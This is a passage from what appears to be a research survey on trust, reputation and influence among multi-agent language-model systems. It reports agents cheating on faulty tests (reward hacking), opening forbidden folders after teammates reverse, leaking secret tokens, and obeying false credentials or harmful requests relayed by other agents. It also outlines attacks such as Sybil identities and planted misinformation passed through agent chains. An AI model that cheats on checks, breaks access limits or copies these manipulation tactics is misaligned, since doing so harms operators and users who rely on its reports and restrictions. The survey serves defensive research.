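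*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) uses trust to restrict what an agent can do. The system gives an agent five scores, for the accuracy of its claims, its behavior, whether it keeps to its role, its social accountability and its institutional accountability. A low accuracy score also lowers the other four. The system checks the combined score at every step, and the agent keeps a risky permission only while that score is above a threshold. A polite agent that starts giving false answers therefore loses that permission.

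In one simulation, an agent's accuracy dropped from about 90% to 30% while its behaviour stayed agreeable. It lost the permission after 3.1 steps on average. But by the scheme's formulas, three steps lower the accuracy score only from about 0.75 to 0.68, so the combined score must have been close to the threshold of 0.55 before the attack began. A reliable agent might therefore lose access after a little bad luck. The scheme also assumes that every score comes from an informative check. If the hijacked coder's backdoored code passes the tests, the coder's accuracy score stays high and it keeps its permissions.

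### Gossip

Agents can also exchange opinions directly, without a common database. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) varied how far these opinions travelled among agents that learn by trial and error. Each agent judged what it saw, then averaged its opinions with those of agents within a certain radius, as in DeGroot's model.

One experiment used a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting but everyone is better off if all cooperate. Fifteen agents played in groups of up to five that changed every round. They learned to defect without reputation, but cooperated in about 95% of rounds with it, whether opinions spread a short distance or reached everyone. Wu and Silva suggest that sharing opinions added little because the constant reshuffling let agents observe most of the others directly.

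The reward formula could also explain the result. Training added each agent's reputation, between −1 and 1, to its points from the game. In a cooperative group, an agent that always cooperates gets 2 points from the game and up to 1 for its reputation. One that always defects gets 3 from the game but loses up to 1. Cooperating therefore scores higher even if nobody treats a defector differently. The experiment shows that agents cooperate when the designer rewards them for a good reputation, which is a weaker result than showing that reputation produces cooperation by changing how others respond.

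Wider gossip helped more in the other game, Harvest. Ten agents picked apples that grew back only if some were left nearby, and they could temporarily remove one another from the field. Earnings fell to about 50 per agent without reputation, as the agents stripped the field, but rose above 110 with it and were highest when gossip reached everyone. Wider gossip also made the harvest more sustainable. However, earnings were least equal when gossip reached everyone, perhaps because all the agents then recognised the same offenders and kept removing them. An agent with an undeserved bad reputation would suffer in the same way. Wu and Silva assumed that all gossip was truthful, so the experiment doesn't measure how often that would happen.

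#### Gossip among language models

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied gossip among language models in a system called ALIGN. In the main game, one agent decides whether to give up $c$ so that another gains a larger benefit $b$. The two never meet again, so the recipient cannot return the favour. Instead, it publishes a comment about the donor that future donors can read. The comment's tone can range from praise to harsh criticism.

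If agents alternate between giving and receiving and refuse to help anyone reported for defecting, the value of always cooperating is

$$-c + \gamma b - \gamma^2 c + \gamma^3 b - \dots = \frac{\gamma b - c}{1-\gamma^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the value of a point next round relative to one now. A defector gets nothing from then on, so cooperation is worthwhile if $\gamma \ge c/b$. Without gossip, defection is always better. The table shows how often donors cooperated in the version of the game with no fixed end.

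| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

Gossip increased cooperation in every model, although the averages come from only five runs each and the three lowest results varied widely between runs. The prompts also helped by telling agents to maximise their own long-term payoff and pointing out that others might act on the published messages. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the comments with a 0 or a 1 without explaining which was good, cooperation dropped sharply. Even when the researchers explained the scores, several models did worse than with full comments.

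False gossip had limited success. Two colluding agents that always defected praised each other and criticised everyone else, but on most of the models the regular agents still earned more than the colluders. Agents could compare the gossip with their own experience and discount the lies. However, the test included only two liars, and Cairn's ratings also withstood slander until the slanderers approached half of the raters.

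The theory gives little reason to expect honest reports. In the proof that gossip can sustain cooperation, a recipient's payoff does not depend on what it reports, so it neither gains nor loses by lying. A compromised agent has a reason to lie if its controller wants to ruin a competitor, and the game has no penalty for false reports.

### Attacks missing from the tests

When the same people design the defence and the attack, the attack may be one that the defence handles easily. In *DGTEN*, Usman and Lee (2025) trained a neural network to predict trust ratings between Bitcoin traders and tested it against false ratings. To promote an untrustworthy trader, their script picks accounts as far from that trader in the graph as possible and adds one false rating from each. The defence discards ratings between accounts that have little in common. Accounts far apart in the graph share no neighbours,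 so these false ratings should be the easiest for it to recognise. An attacker whose accounts had first dealt with some of the trader's partners would be harder to catch.

The choice of attacks also explains how these schemes can do well in simulations despite the impossibility results. Cheng and Friedman proved that every symmetric reputation function that does not score everyone equally is vulnerable to some attack with fake identities, but a simulation with a fixed list of attacks may not include one that works.

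Cairn's formula gives every rating the same weight, so one attacker with enough accounts can outnumber the honest raters. Cairn requires a key to submit ratings, so its security depends on how hard it is to get many keys. RepuLink has no seed agents and no restarts. If the coder and a Sybil trusted and endorsed only each other, they would absorb all the reputation in its forward step, as they did in EigenTrust without seeds. *TrustFlow* gives every agent a base reputation for its published content, which an attacker could copy along with the rest of the graph, but its tests included at most five attackers. Outside signals that are hard to fake might protect it from this kind of copying.

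*DynaTrust* and trust-gated control avoid this problem when one operator decides which agents may join. This arrangement suits a company's own agents better than an open network. For open networks, a stronger test would let an attacker search for the best attack on each scheme, using as many identities as it could obtain.

In Cairn's simulations, an honest rater always knew immediately whether an answer was right. Real raters can't always tell so soon, because a patch with a hidden backdoor can pass every test and earn a top rating, and someone may discover the backdoor only months later.

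Unlike the theorems on Sybil attacks, the simulations include agents that change after earning trust. But these agents either failed at everything after changing or attacked repeatedly, and no test gave them a reason to wait for one especially valuable job. Under Cairn's normal settings, an agent with 20 fresh top ratings has a score of 0.90. If it then destroys a customer database and receives a single rating of zero, its score only falls to 0.86.

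## Experiments on which senders language-model agents believe and obey

In a simulation, an honest agent discounts a sender by whatever rule its programmer chose. Researchers can't look up such a rule in a language model, so they have to measure how much the model relies on a sender. They give the model the same task several times, change the sender's name, role or the form of its message, and compare the results.

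### Claims from teammates, strangers and tools

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent gives up its own correct answer when another agent sends it a wrong one. For example, the coder may know the right date format from the documentation but receive a wrong one from the searcher. In the experiments, one agent drafted an answer, and a second agent, which had its own evidence such as retrieved passages or the layout of a database, gave the final one. The researchers ran the second agent with and without the draft on five benchmarks of 120 to 200 questions each, using five models in that role.

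Without the draft, the receivers answered 2,667 questions correctly in total. With it, they got 297 of these (11%) wrong, and for one pairing of model and benchmark the share was 32%. The researchers examined 82 of the errors and found that in 77 the receiver had copied the sender's wrong answer. A wrong draft does more harm than the 11% suggests, because the 2,667 also include questions on which the draft was right.

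A model may change its answer on a second attempt even without seeing a draft, so the researchers also tested receivers that way. On the database questions, GPT-4o mini lost 17 correct answers when it saw the draft and 2 when it did not. Receivers still copied the draft when they had first answered on their own, and also when they were instructed to put their evidence first.

Gong and colleagues then varied whether the draft was attributed to a teammate, an "unverified tool output" or no named source. The label made no measurable difference to how often receivers abandoned a correct answer. On the benchmark with enough questions for a firm comparison, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. Merely marking the searcher's messages as unverified is therefore unlikely to give much protection.

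Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found that labels do matter. They gave 12 open-weight models questions from nine tasks, along with the same wrong answer from seven peers. The peers belonged to the model's own group, to another group or to no group. The table shows how often the models dropped their own judgement and adopted the wrong answer.

| Peers | Receiver answers at once | Receiver reasons first |
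|---|---|---|
| No group | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Same group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.6% |

Even meaningless group labels affected which majority the receiver followed. When the prompt assigned the receiver to Group Blue, it followed a wrong blue majority 16.4% of the time and a wrong green majority 4.2% of the time. Across the different kinds of group, receivers followed their own group's wrong majority more often, 21.4% of the time, when one peer from the other group gave the right answer.

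The most likely reason the results differ is that a label matters most when the receiver has little other information. The peers in this experiment gave answers without reasoning, while the drafts in the experiment by Gong and colleagues included reasoning, and the receivers had evidence to compare them with. The right-hand column fits this explanation, because the average differences between groups were too small to be statistically significant once receivers had worked through the question themselves.

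Labels that suggest expertise seem to influence models more than labels that suggest membership. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), a group's credibility label influenced models more than its size did, and human experts influenced them more than other language models did. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that the same false claim swayed models far more often when the prompt credited it to a credible outside source than when the user stated it as a personal belief. Results from a lookup tool were especially persuasive, but most models were swayed nearly as much when a user merely reported that the tool had returned the answer.

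An attacker could use that last result, since a hijacked coder does not need to take over the lookup tool if it can get the same effect by claiming to quote it. Group labels are just as easy to fake. In discussions studied in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents formed factions based on the model names they saw, even when the researchers had shuffled the names to make them false.

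### Requests from other agents

A receiver can do more damage by carrying out a bad request than by believing a bad answer. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether 18 models would carry out a harmful request that came from a user, from a document the agent had retrieved, or from another agent. By their latest figures, 94.4% of the models complied with the user at least once, 83.3% with the document and 100% with the other agent. They conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

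The figures are weak evidence for that conclusion. They correspond to 17, 15 and 18 models, so the results for a user and for another agent differ by only one model. The researchers also counted a model as vulnerable if it complied once in up to 18 attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that complies 10% of the time has a $1 - 0.9^{18}$, or 85%, chance of being counted as vulnerable over 18 attempts. Rates this close to 100% are therefore a poor measure of how often each route works.

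The wording also differed between the routes, because the other agent passed on the request without the persuasive text that surrounded it elsewhere. In a follow-up with three of the models, requests from the other agent failed when the tool was more limited, but succeeded again with a more flexible tool. Requests from the user and the document still succeeded with the limited tool. The study does establish that a model which refuses a user may still comply with an agent. Three models resisted at least one of the other routes but complied when another agent asked.

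#### Credentials make agents act, true or false

The coder may have a good reason to obey the planner if the planner holds a valid credential. Zhu, Chen and colleagues model who can speak, who can approve and who can act as three separate structures. They tested how credentials affect a language model's decisions. Each task had two versions, and the agent read exactly the same text in both, but a claim such as "the expense is approved" was true in only one of them.

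In a study with 24 tasks, some claims arrived unsigned and others came with an authenticated identity and a delegated right to approve. The credentials raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 requested the protected action based on false claims by 33 to 42 percentage points, and raised Nemotron 3 Super's rate by 33 to 38 points. Requests based on true claims rose by about the same amount. The agents read the same text for true and false claims and could not tell them apart, so the informative result is the size of the increase. The agents treated evidence of who made a claim as a reason to act on what it said.

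This study changed identity and authority together, so it cannot separate their effects. A later study, with 60 tasks and three models, added a verified identity without any right to approve. Claude requested the action for 0% of false claims with or without the identity, and Llama 4 Maverick did so for 98.3% either way. Nemotron's rate fell from 50% to 0% with the identity, but it also acted on far fewer true claims, so it had become more reluctant in general rather than better at spotting false ones. Irrelevant metadata in the same format raised Nemotron's rate to 83.3%, so it may not have been reacting to the identity.

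Llama did react to visible defects in a credential, making requests for false claims 52 points less often when the credential was out of date or covered something else than when it was valid. An agent can read a date in a message, but the payment tool has to check a cryptographic signature because the agent cannot verify it by reading.

The authority cut is the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to get a false claim past the payment tool. It does not limit what a model requests. In a further study, Nemotron requested the protected action for 40–50% of false claims in several settings where the attacker had compromised too few signers to produce a valid proof.

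Claude never did so below the cut. Once the attacker reached the cut, Claude requested the action for 40% of false claims under a one-signature rule and for 33% under a rule that required two particular signers. It seems to have believed claims that had enough signatures, which is reasonable as long as the signers are honest. Under a two-of-three rule, however, it acted on only 0.8% of true claims. This much caution protects against a lone compromised signer, but it also means that legitimate expenses are hardly ever paid.

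### Managers and high-status speakers

An agent's place in a hierarchy can also give it influence. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave six models pairs of roles such as principal and teacher, or head chef and sous chef. In some conversations one agent tried to change the other's mind, and in others it made an unsafe request. They ran each kind with the higher-status agent doing the persuading or requesting, and again with the lower-status agent doing it.

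The higher-status speaker persuaded its partner more often in all six models, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. For GPT-5, success rose from 15.7% to 18.2%. Status also increased compliance with unsafe requests by 2.0 to 3.7 points, which is small in absolute terms but large relative to the starting rates. GPT-5's compliance rose from 5.2% to 7.4%. Another model judged who was persuaded and who complied, and human annotators agreed with it in about 80% of cases, so differences of two points should be treated with some caution.

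None of those speakers could force anyone to do anything. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) gave one agent power over the others. Teams of five agents wrote market reports about 43 laptops. Each laptop got one report from a team whose manager could reject work and order up to two revisions, and one from a team whose manager could only comment. The 86 runs formed 43 matched pairs, with the same models in the same roles in both teams of each pair.

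Teams whose manager lacked this power wrote slightly better reports. A panel of five models rated their usefulness at 4.72 out of 5, against 4.62 for the other teams. The effect was 0.42 standard deviations of the differences between pairs for usefulness and 0.34 for clarity. Reports written under a manager with power contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", and used about 50% more tokens. Both groups' reports were equally accurate about the laptops' specifications.

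Agachan and colleagues attribute the loss to the revisions. First drafts written under a manager who could reject work contained no more hedging than reports from teams whose manager could not, and each revision was associated with a 0.14-point drop in clarity. This correlation doesn't show that revising made reports less clear, because managers are more likely to send back reports that are already weak. Authority was also not the only difference between the teams, since the manager who could reject work read everything the team had written, while the other read only the latest contribution.

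The writers faced no penalty for ignoring an order, so their compliance came from the model itself. The manager had no reliable way to know whether its criticism was right. Trust was misplaced even though no agent was compromised, because the writer deferred to an agent that had the right to demand changes but had not shown that it could improve the text. Agachan and colleagues add that authority helps when the manager can verify the work, but their experiment does not show this, because accuracy was already high in both kinds of team.

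### How a trusted relay hides the source

In all of these experiments, the receiver saw a label naming the sender, even if the label was false. In a longer chain of agents, the receiver may not see the original source. Suppose the searcher reads a hostile forum, forms an opinion of a software library and reports it to the planner. The planner knows that the searcher is honest and usually right, but doesn't know that the forum exists.

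Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, reproduced this situation using Taiwan's 2025 votes on whether to remove elected officials from office. They had chains of three agents judge 32 of these cases, using GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in nine combinations. Every agent received the same background from Wikipedia and the officials' Facebook pages. The first agent also read ten real social-media comments, selected so that most favoured removal. It then passed on a position, a confidence level and a short reason.

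The agents gave their positions on a seven-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from −1 (strongly against removal) to +1 (strongly in favour). The effect of the comments is the difference between a chain whose first agent read them and the same chain without them:

$$\delta_h = \text{average of } \left(s_h^{\text{comments}} - s_h^{\text{no comments}}\right)$$

Here $s_h$ is the position of the agent at place $h$ in the chain. The effect was +0.171 at the first agent, +0.105 at the second and +0.078 at the third. It fell by more than half over two handoffs, although neither of the later agents could have known there was anything to correct.

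Hsu and colleagues attribute the decline to what each receiver concluded from the evidence alone, which they measured separately. In 366 of the 576 handoffs, the inherited position differed from the receiver's own conclusion. The receiver moved away from the inherited position in 42% of these handoffs, and on average it went about a quarter of the way towards its own conclusion. This resembles the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which an agent's pull towards its own view limits a sender's influence. A longer chain would not necessarily remove the effect. The second agent kept 61% of the first agent's shift, but the third kept 74% of the second's, so the decline may have been levelling off.

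Most of the influence came from the written reasons. The researchers showed this by repeating the experiment with parts of the message removed and measuring drift, the distance between an agent's position and its own reading of the evidence.

| What the next agent receives | Average drift of the second and third agents |
|---|---|
| Position, confidence and reason | +0.097 |
| Reason only | +0.067 |
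| Position and confidence only | +0.021 |

Drift could in principle arise in a chain that had never seen the comments, and the researchers did not run such chains with shortened messages. With full messages, little of the drift arose without the comments. Their average effect on the later agents was +0.091, leaving only 0.006 of the drift to other causes. A system that passes on scores instead of prose would therefore have blocked most of this attack, but it would also have discarded the honest agents' reasons. Even a reason given on its own may reveal the sender's position.

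Reading the messages would not have exposed the attack. The first agents repeated a claim from the comments in only 4.9% of their reasons, and in the other 95.1% their positions still moved by 0.147. The only trace the researchers found was a more negative tone. Someone checking the searcher's report for false statements might find none, because the forum had changed how the searcher weighed true statements.

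A reputation score does not help the planner here, because the searcher may deserve a high score for honesty and skill, and the planner cannot lower its trust in a forum that nobody mentioned. Hsu and colleagues recommend keeping a record of where the information came from. To catch this attack, the record would have to list everything the searcher read, not just the sources it cites.

An agent can lose track of where information came from even before passing it on. When users gave coding agents misleading advice in *XYEval* (2026), the agents sometimes presented the advice as their own hypothesis. *Mine or Yours?* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which receivers with direct access to another agent's internal memory mistook that agent's assigned priority for their own. They never did this when the priority arrived as signed text instead. The signature may not fully explain the difference,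 because the text was also separate from the receiver's own instructions.

#### Copies of the same model

In the 366 handoffs where the inherited position differed from the receiver's own reading, the receiver repeated exactly that position 76% of the time if the sender was the same model and 53% of the time if it was a different one. Hsu and colleagues infer that receivers respond to who sent the message, but the receivers read only that "a previous commentator" had offered a judgement, so they cannot have been following a name. Perhaps a model is more easily convinced by reasons like those it would have written itself.

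This makes three copies of one model a doubtful substitute for three independent reviewers. The effect on the whole chain is less certain. Among the later agents, the comments had an average effect of 0.116 when all three agents were the same model and 0.079 when they were different, but this difference could be due to chance. The choice of the first agent mattered more clearly, as the comments moved Claude by 0.28, GPT-4.1 by 0.17 and Gemini by 0.07.

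### Learning from what teammates do

A sender can also influence a receiver without addressing it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. An agent could report the error, or break its instructions and cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required. In most of the experiments, agents could also open a record of code that their teammates had submitted.

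The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, about 80% of which ran GPT-5.6 Luna. When working alone, 7% of the agents cheated. In teams whose record built up over several rounds, 94% cheated after seeing the system accept a teammate's cheating, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

Vaid then varied what happened to the cheat and what other agents said about it. The results below all come from GPT-5.6 Luna, but they span several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

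| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat without a label | 64% |
| A cheat without a label, endorsed by the cheater in the team chat | 63% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat without a label, with an honest teammate's warning in the chat | 21% |
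| An accepted cheat, with the same kind of warning | 82% |

The system's acceptance of a cheat made agents much more likely to cheat, but the cheater's endorsement had no additional effect. Telling agents what the system accepts increased cheating even when they had no cheat to copy. When lone agents read one sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams with an empty record and no such sentence. The agents seem to have taken the automatic check as permission and relied on it more than on the teammate. Consistent with this, the internal activity of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, after an accepted cheat was about halfway between its activity when working alone and when told that cheating was allowed.

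Permission does not fully explain the cheating, because seeing a rejected cheat still led a third of agents to cheat. Vaid suggests that the record also shows agents how to cheat, since it contains code that passed when every honest solution had failed.

Honest agents had some influence, but how much depended on when and where they gave their warnings. Cheating was 21% when a warning came before acceptance and 82% when the same sort of warning came afterwards. A note that an honest agent left in the record itself, above its own code, made almost no difference. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no acceptance labels, cheating was at 12% after three rounds when honest agents gave warnings and 30% when they stayed silent.

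#### Arguments and changes of mind

Check Point, a security company, found an even sharper contrast between what teammates argue and what they do. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes the experiment, which used one unnamed frontier model. The agent had to write a financial report that needed a file from a folder it was not allowed to open. Before each step, it read messages that the researchers had written in advance for ten teammates.

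Without pressure from teammates, the agent opened the restricted folder in 33% of runs. It broke the rule less often when teammates pressed it to open the folder. The rate fell to 11% when they insisted that the restriction no longer applied, to 9% when they argued that the benefits outweighed the costs, and to 17% when one asked for a favour in return for earlier help.

In other runs, teammates first agreed to respect the rule and later reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and asked for nothing. One such reversal raised the rate from 33% to 48%. In the main experiment, the rate was 44% without reversals, 74% with four and 98% with eight.

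Reports of rule-breaking alone cannot explain the difference, because the teammates who insisted that the restriction was gone also claimed that several of them had read the file. Laurmaa suggests that agents take a change of mind as a sign of new information, but easily recognise pressure from a teammate that pushes for a violation from the start. An attacker could exploit this by having a hijacked agent support the rule first and then change its mind. The gain from one agent is modest, but eight Sybil identities on a shared message board might make a violation almost certain.

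The agent never named a teammate as its reason in more than 400 violations that followed a reversal, and about 90% of the time it gave no explanation. As with the social-media comments, the influence was visible only in a comparison between runs with and without the messages. The percentages will not carry over to other tasks, because the researchers had tuned the scenario so that the agent would start out undecided, when outside influence shows most.

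### Task, model or kind of message?

These experiments seem to disagree about whether receivers are sceptical or gullible, partly because they measure different things. Hsu and colleagues emphasise that receivers discount an inherited position, yet their receivers kept it unchanged in 58% of the handoffs where it conflicted with their own reading. Gong and colleagues emphasise that receivers abandon correct answers, but their receivers did so on only 11% of the questions they could answer alone. The two figures are not directly comparable, because many of the drafts in Gong and colleagues' experiment were correct, but they give no reason to think that Hsu and colleagues' receivers were more independent.

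The task matters mainly because it determines what the receiver can check. Receivers that reasoned through a question themselves followed a wrong majority half as often. The agents that had to decide whether an expense was approved could check nothing, so they had to rely on credentials and other cues. But evidence does not fully protect receivers, since those that copied wrong drafts had enough of it to answer correctly.

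Differences between models can be just as large when the task and the message stay the same. When agents could see a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while nearly every GPT-5.6 Luna agent cheated. Claude models are not consistently hard to influence, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, was the most easily swayed by social-media comments, and Vaid also cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Developers therefore have to test the specific model on the kind of task it will perform.

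The effect of the kind of message is clearest, because several experiments varied it for a single model. Giving reasons made a sender more influential in the political chains but less influential with Check Point's agent, probably because that agent had an explicit rule and arguing against it drew attention to the conflict. The agent told one teammate that the rule was "categorical". Acceptance by a test, or colleagues suddenly changing their minds, suggests instead that the rule no longer applies. This would also explain why the cheater's endorsement had no effect in Vaid's teams.

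The explanation does not cover every case. Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* describes 181 trials with nine models in which other agents openly demanded a secret token in exchange for help. Agents had instructions to keep the token secret but gave it up 15% of the time, compared with 2% in an ordinary help forum. Most of the leaks came from two families of open-weight models, so the choice of model may explain some of the contrast with Check Point.

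If this is right, even a separate number for each direction is not enough to describe how much one agent relies on another. The same receivers drifted by 0.097 or 0.021 depending on whether the same sender included its reasons. A trust weight measured with one kind of message may therefore be badly wrong for another kind.

Making receivers more sceptical of everything would not solve the problem. In a persuasion game in *Verification Required* (2026), a receiver became more suspicious when the sender's claims were harder to verify, but it still made worse decisions. Discarding messages has a cost too, which Gong and colleagues measured. Suppose a filter removes drafts that it believes to be wrong. Removing a wrong draft raises accuracy by $g$ percentage points and removing a correct one lowers it by $l$, so the filter helps only if the share of removed drafts that really are wrong exceeds

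$$p = \frac{l}{g+l}$$

That share is 66% on the database questions, where $g = 10.9$ and $l = 20.7$. On a set of questions that required combining several documents, removing a wrong draft gained 1.7 points and removing a correct one lost 25.4, so the filter would have to be right 94% of the time.

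## Experiments on whether language-model agents learn whom to trust

Most of the receivers in those experiments had no history with the sender, so they relied on labels, credentials and the wording of the message. An agent that works with the same partners every day could also use its experience of them. To do so, it would have to judge which partners are reliable and then rely on them more than on the others. Researchers have tested both steps, and an agent that manages the first can still fail at the second.

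### Finding the reliable peer

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, gave models a multiple-choice question, four peers' answers to it, and a record of how the same peers had answered five earlier questions. In the adversarial version, one peer was always right and the other three were always wrong. One language model wrote all four peers' answers, so the models being tested could infer little from writing style about which peer was reliable.

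The record did not include the correct answers, so a model had to work out which peers had been right. Only the reliable peer ever answered correctly, so a model could identify it from a single old question that the model could answer with confidence. The table shows how often models named the reliable peer. MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The ranges cover versions with and without the peers' reasoning on the new question.

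| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98–100% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 90–92.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93% | 85–90% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for the task | 97–99% | 50–52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 82–87% | 40–42% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

The test sets had only 90 and 40 questions. On GPQA, 40% means 16 correct choices, where guessing would give about 10.

The small models probably did worse on GPQA because they could not answer the old questions either. If so, an agent can most easily learn whom to trust in subjects where it needs the least help. A planner that cannot read code would need test results or user complaints to learn which coder is good. Real peers are also less uniform than those in these experiments. *Σ-Mem* (2026) gives the example of a peer that is reliable in mathematics but fails at questions that require looking up facts.

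#### Using the record

A model may ignore its peers' track record even when the record is in its prompt. In an earlier experiment with two peers, Zhou and colleagues trained two small models only to give right answers. They swapped the peers' roles on the last question, so that the reliable peer was wrong and the unreliable one was right. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. When the peers explained their reasoning, the swap changed accuracy by about 5 percentage points at most. But when both peers were wrong, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 20–49%. So the models depended on their peers, but chose between them by how convincing the latest answers looked.

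To address this, the researchers split the task in two. The model first reads only the record and writes down which peer is most reliable. It then receives this judgement with the new question and the peers' answers, but without the record. When the researchers rewarded a model for naming the reliable peer without splitting the task, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 73% to 62%, because it learned to guess the peer from the current answers.

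With the split, recognising the reliable peer usually led to better answers. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash answered 85.6% of questions correctly alone, 84.4% when it saw the peers' answers without a record, and 97.8% with the two-step method. On GPQA, Qwen3-8B answered 75% of questions correctly when it had named the reliable peer and 33% when it had not. For DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 85% and 67%, although the second is based on only six questions. The old questions came from a separate pool, so harder new questions are unlikely to explain these differences.

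The same method makes a model vulnerable to a trusted peer that becomes unreliable. When the peers' roles were swapped, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on GPQA fell from 97.5% to 35%, below the 90% it achieves alone. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by only 10 points, perhaps because it checked the trusted answer more carefully. A hijacked coder creates the same situation, a risk that Zhou and colleagues acknowledge and leave to future work.

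### Reasoning about trust between others

In these tests the model saw the peers' work. An agent in a larger network may instead have to reason from a graph of who trusts whom. *LLM4Trust* tested this kind of reasoning with five tasks. The table gives the share of correct answers, first without guidance and then with rules from the trust literature in the prompt.

| Task | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
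|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry: does trust run the other way? | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Context: does trust carry over to a new context? | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Time: when did the first chain of trust form? | 85% / 84% | 82% / 80% | 91% / 89% |
| One chain: how strong is trust along it? | 16% / 98% | 16% / 100% | 5% / 100% |
| Several chains: what range do they give? | 15% / 82% | 52% / 94% | 71% / 94% |

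The perfect scores are less impressive because the right answer to every asymmetry and context question was zero. A model could score 100% by answering zero whenever the graph lacked the exact edge in the question. Still, GPT-3.5 scored only 19% on asymmetry without guidance, so the task was not trivial for older models. Combining several chains became much harder as the graphs grew.

The models also predicted trust between real users. Given three examples, DeepSeek-V3 correctly classified 88.1% of pairs on Epinions, the same as a specialised neural network trained on more than half a million labelled links. But the predictions were easy to corrupt. On a Bitcoin exchange, flipping 30% of the nearby trust ratings at random lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by 11 points on a 100-point scale that counts trust and distrust equally. The score fell by 22 points when the false ratings also carried recent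 dates, and by 36 when the three examples were false. So giving recent evidence more weight, the usual remedy for outdated records, also helps an attacker who supplies recent false ratings.

### Trust that nobody earned

*Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pleasant conversation leads one model to trust another, even though, unlike a record of good work, it is not a reason to do so. The experiments used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, with the same model as truster and trustee. In some runs, the two models made small talk for three turns each. In others, the truster saw a friendly conversation that the researchers had written, or its instructions described a long and close collaboration. Some runs combined such instructions with small talk.

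The researchers then measured trust in three ways. They asked the truster 18 questions from a psychological scale for close relationships, such as whether it found its partner dependable. They offered the truster investments of up to $100,000 that would pay off only if the partner shared the proceeds. Finally, they had the partner argue against the truster's answers to contentious questions, using the same arguments regardless of what had happened earlier.

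Every way of building trust made the models significantly easier to persuade. Results on the other measures varied by model. After small talk, GPT-4o and Gemini reported trusting their partner more, while DeepSeek's questionnaire answers barely changed. Gemini also invested more, but DeepSeek invested less when the stakes were high.

Across the different ways of building trust, correlations between the questionnaire, investment and persuasion results ranged from weak to strongly negative. For instance, adding small talk to trusting instructions helped most with persuasion and least with investments. Asking an agent whether it trusts another is therefore a poor way to find out how easily the other could mislead it, and so is looking at its investments, even though they are a form of behaviour. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the stated trust is partly flattery, since the partner itself asked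 the questions.

### Paying to check a teammate

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by how much an agent spends on checking other agents. Four agents need a four-part password to escape from a room, and each knows one part. An agent can pay a coin to check another agent's part, or save the coin and use the part unchecked. An agent that enters a wrong password dies, and if nobody enters a password, a random agent dies. Three agents ran on the model under test, and a script controlled the fourth.

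The table shows the average number of checks per game. The last column shows the share of checks that went to the scripted agent, first for models without memory of earlier games and then for models that remembered the agent's only failure, which was in the first game.

| Model | No memory | Teammate always right | After one early failure | Share aimed at the teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% → 25% |
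| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% → 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% → 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% → 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% → 22% |

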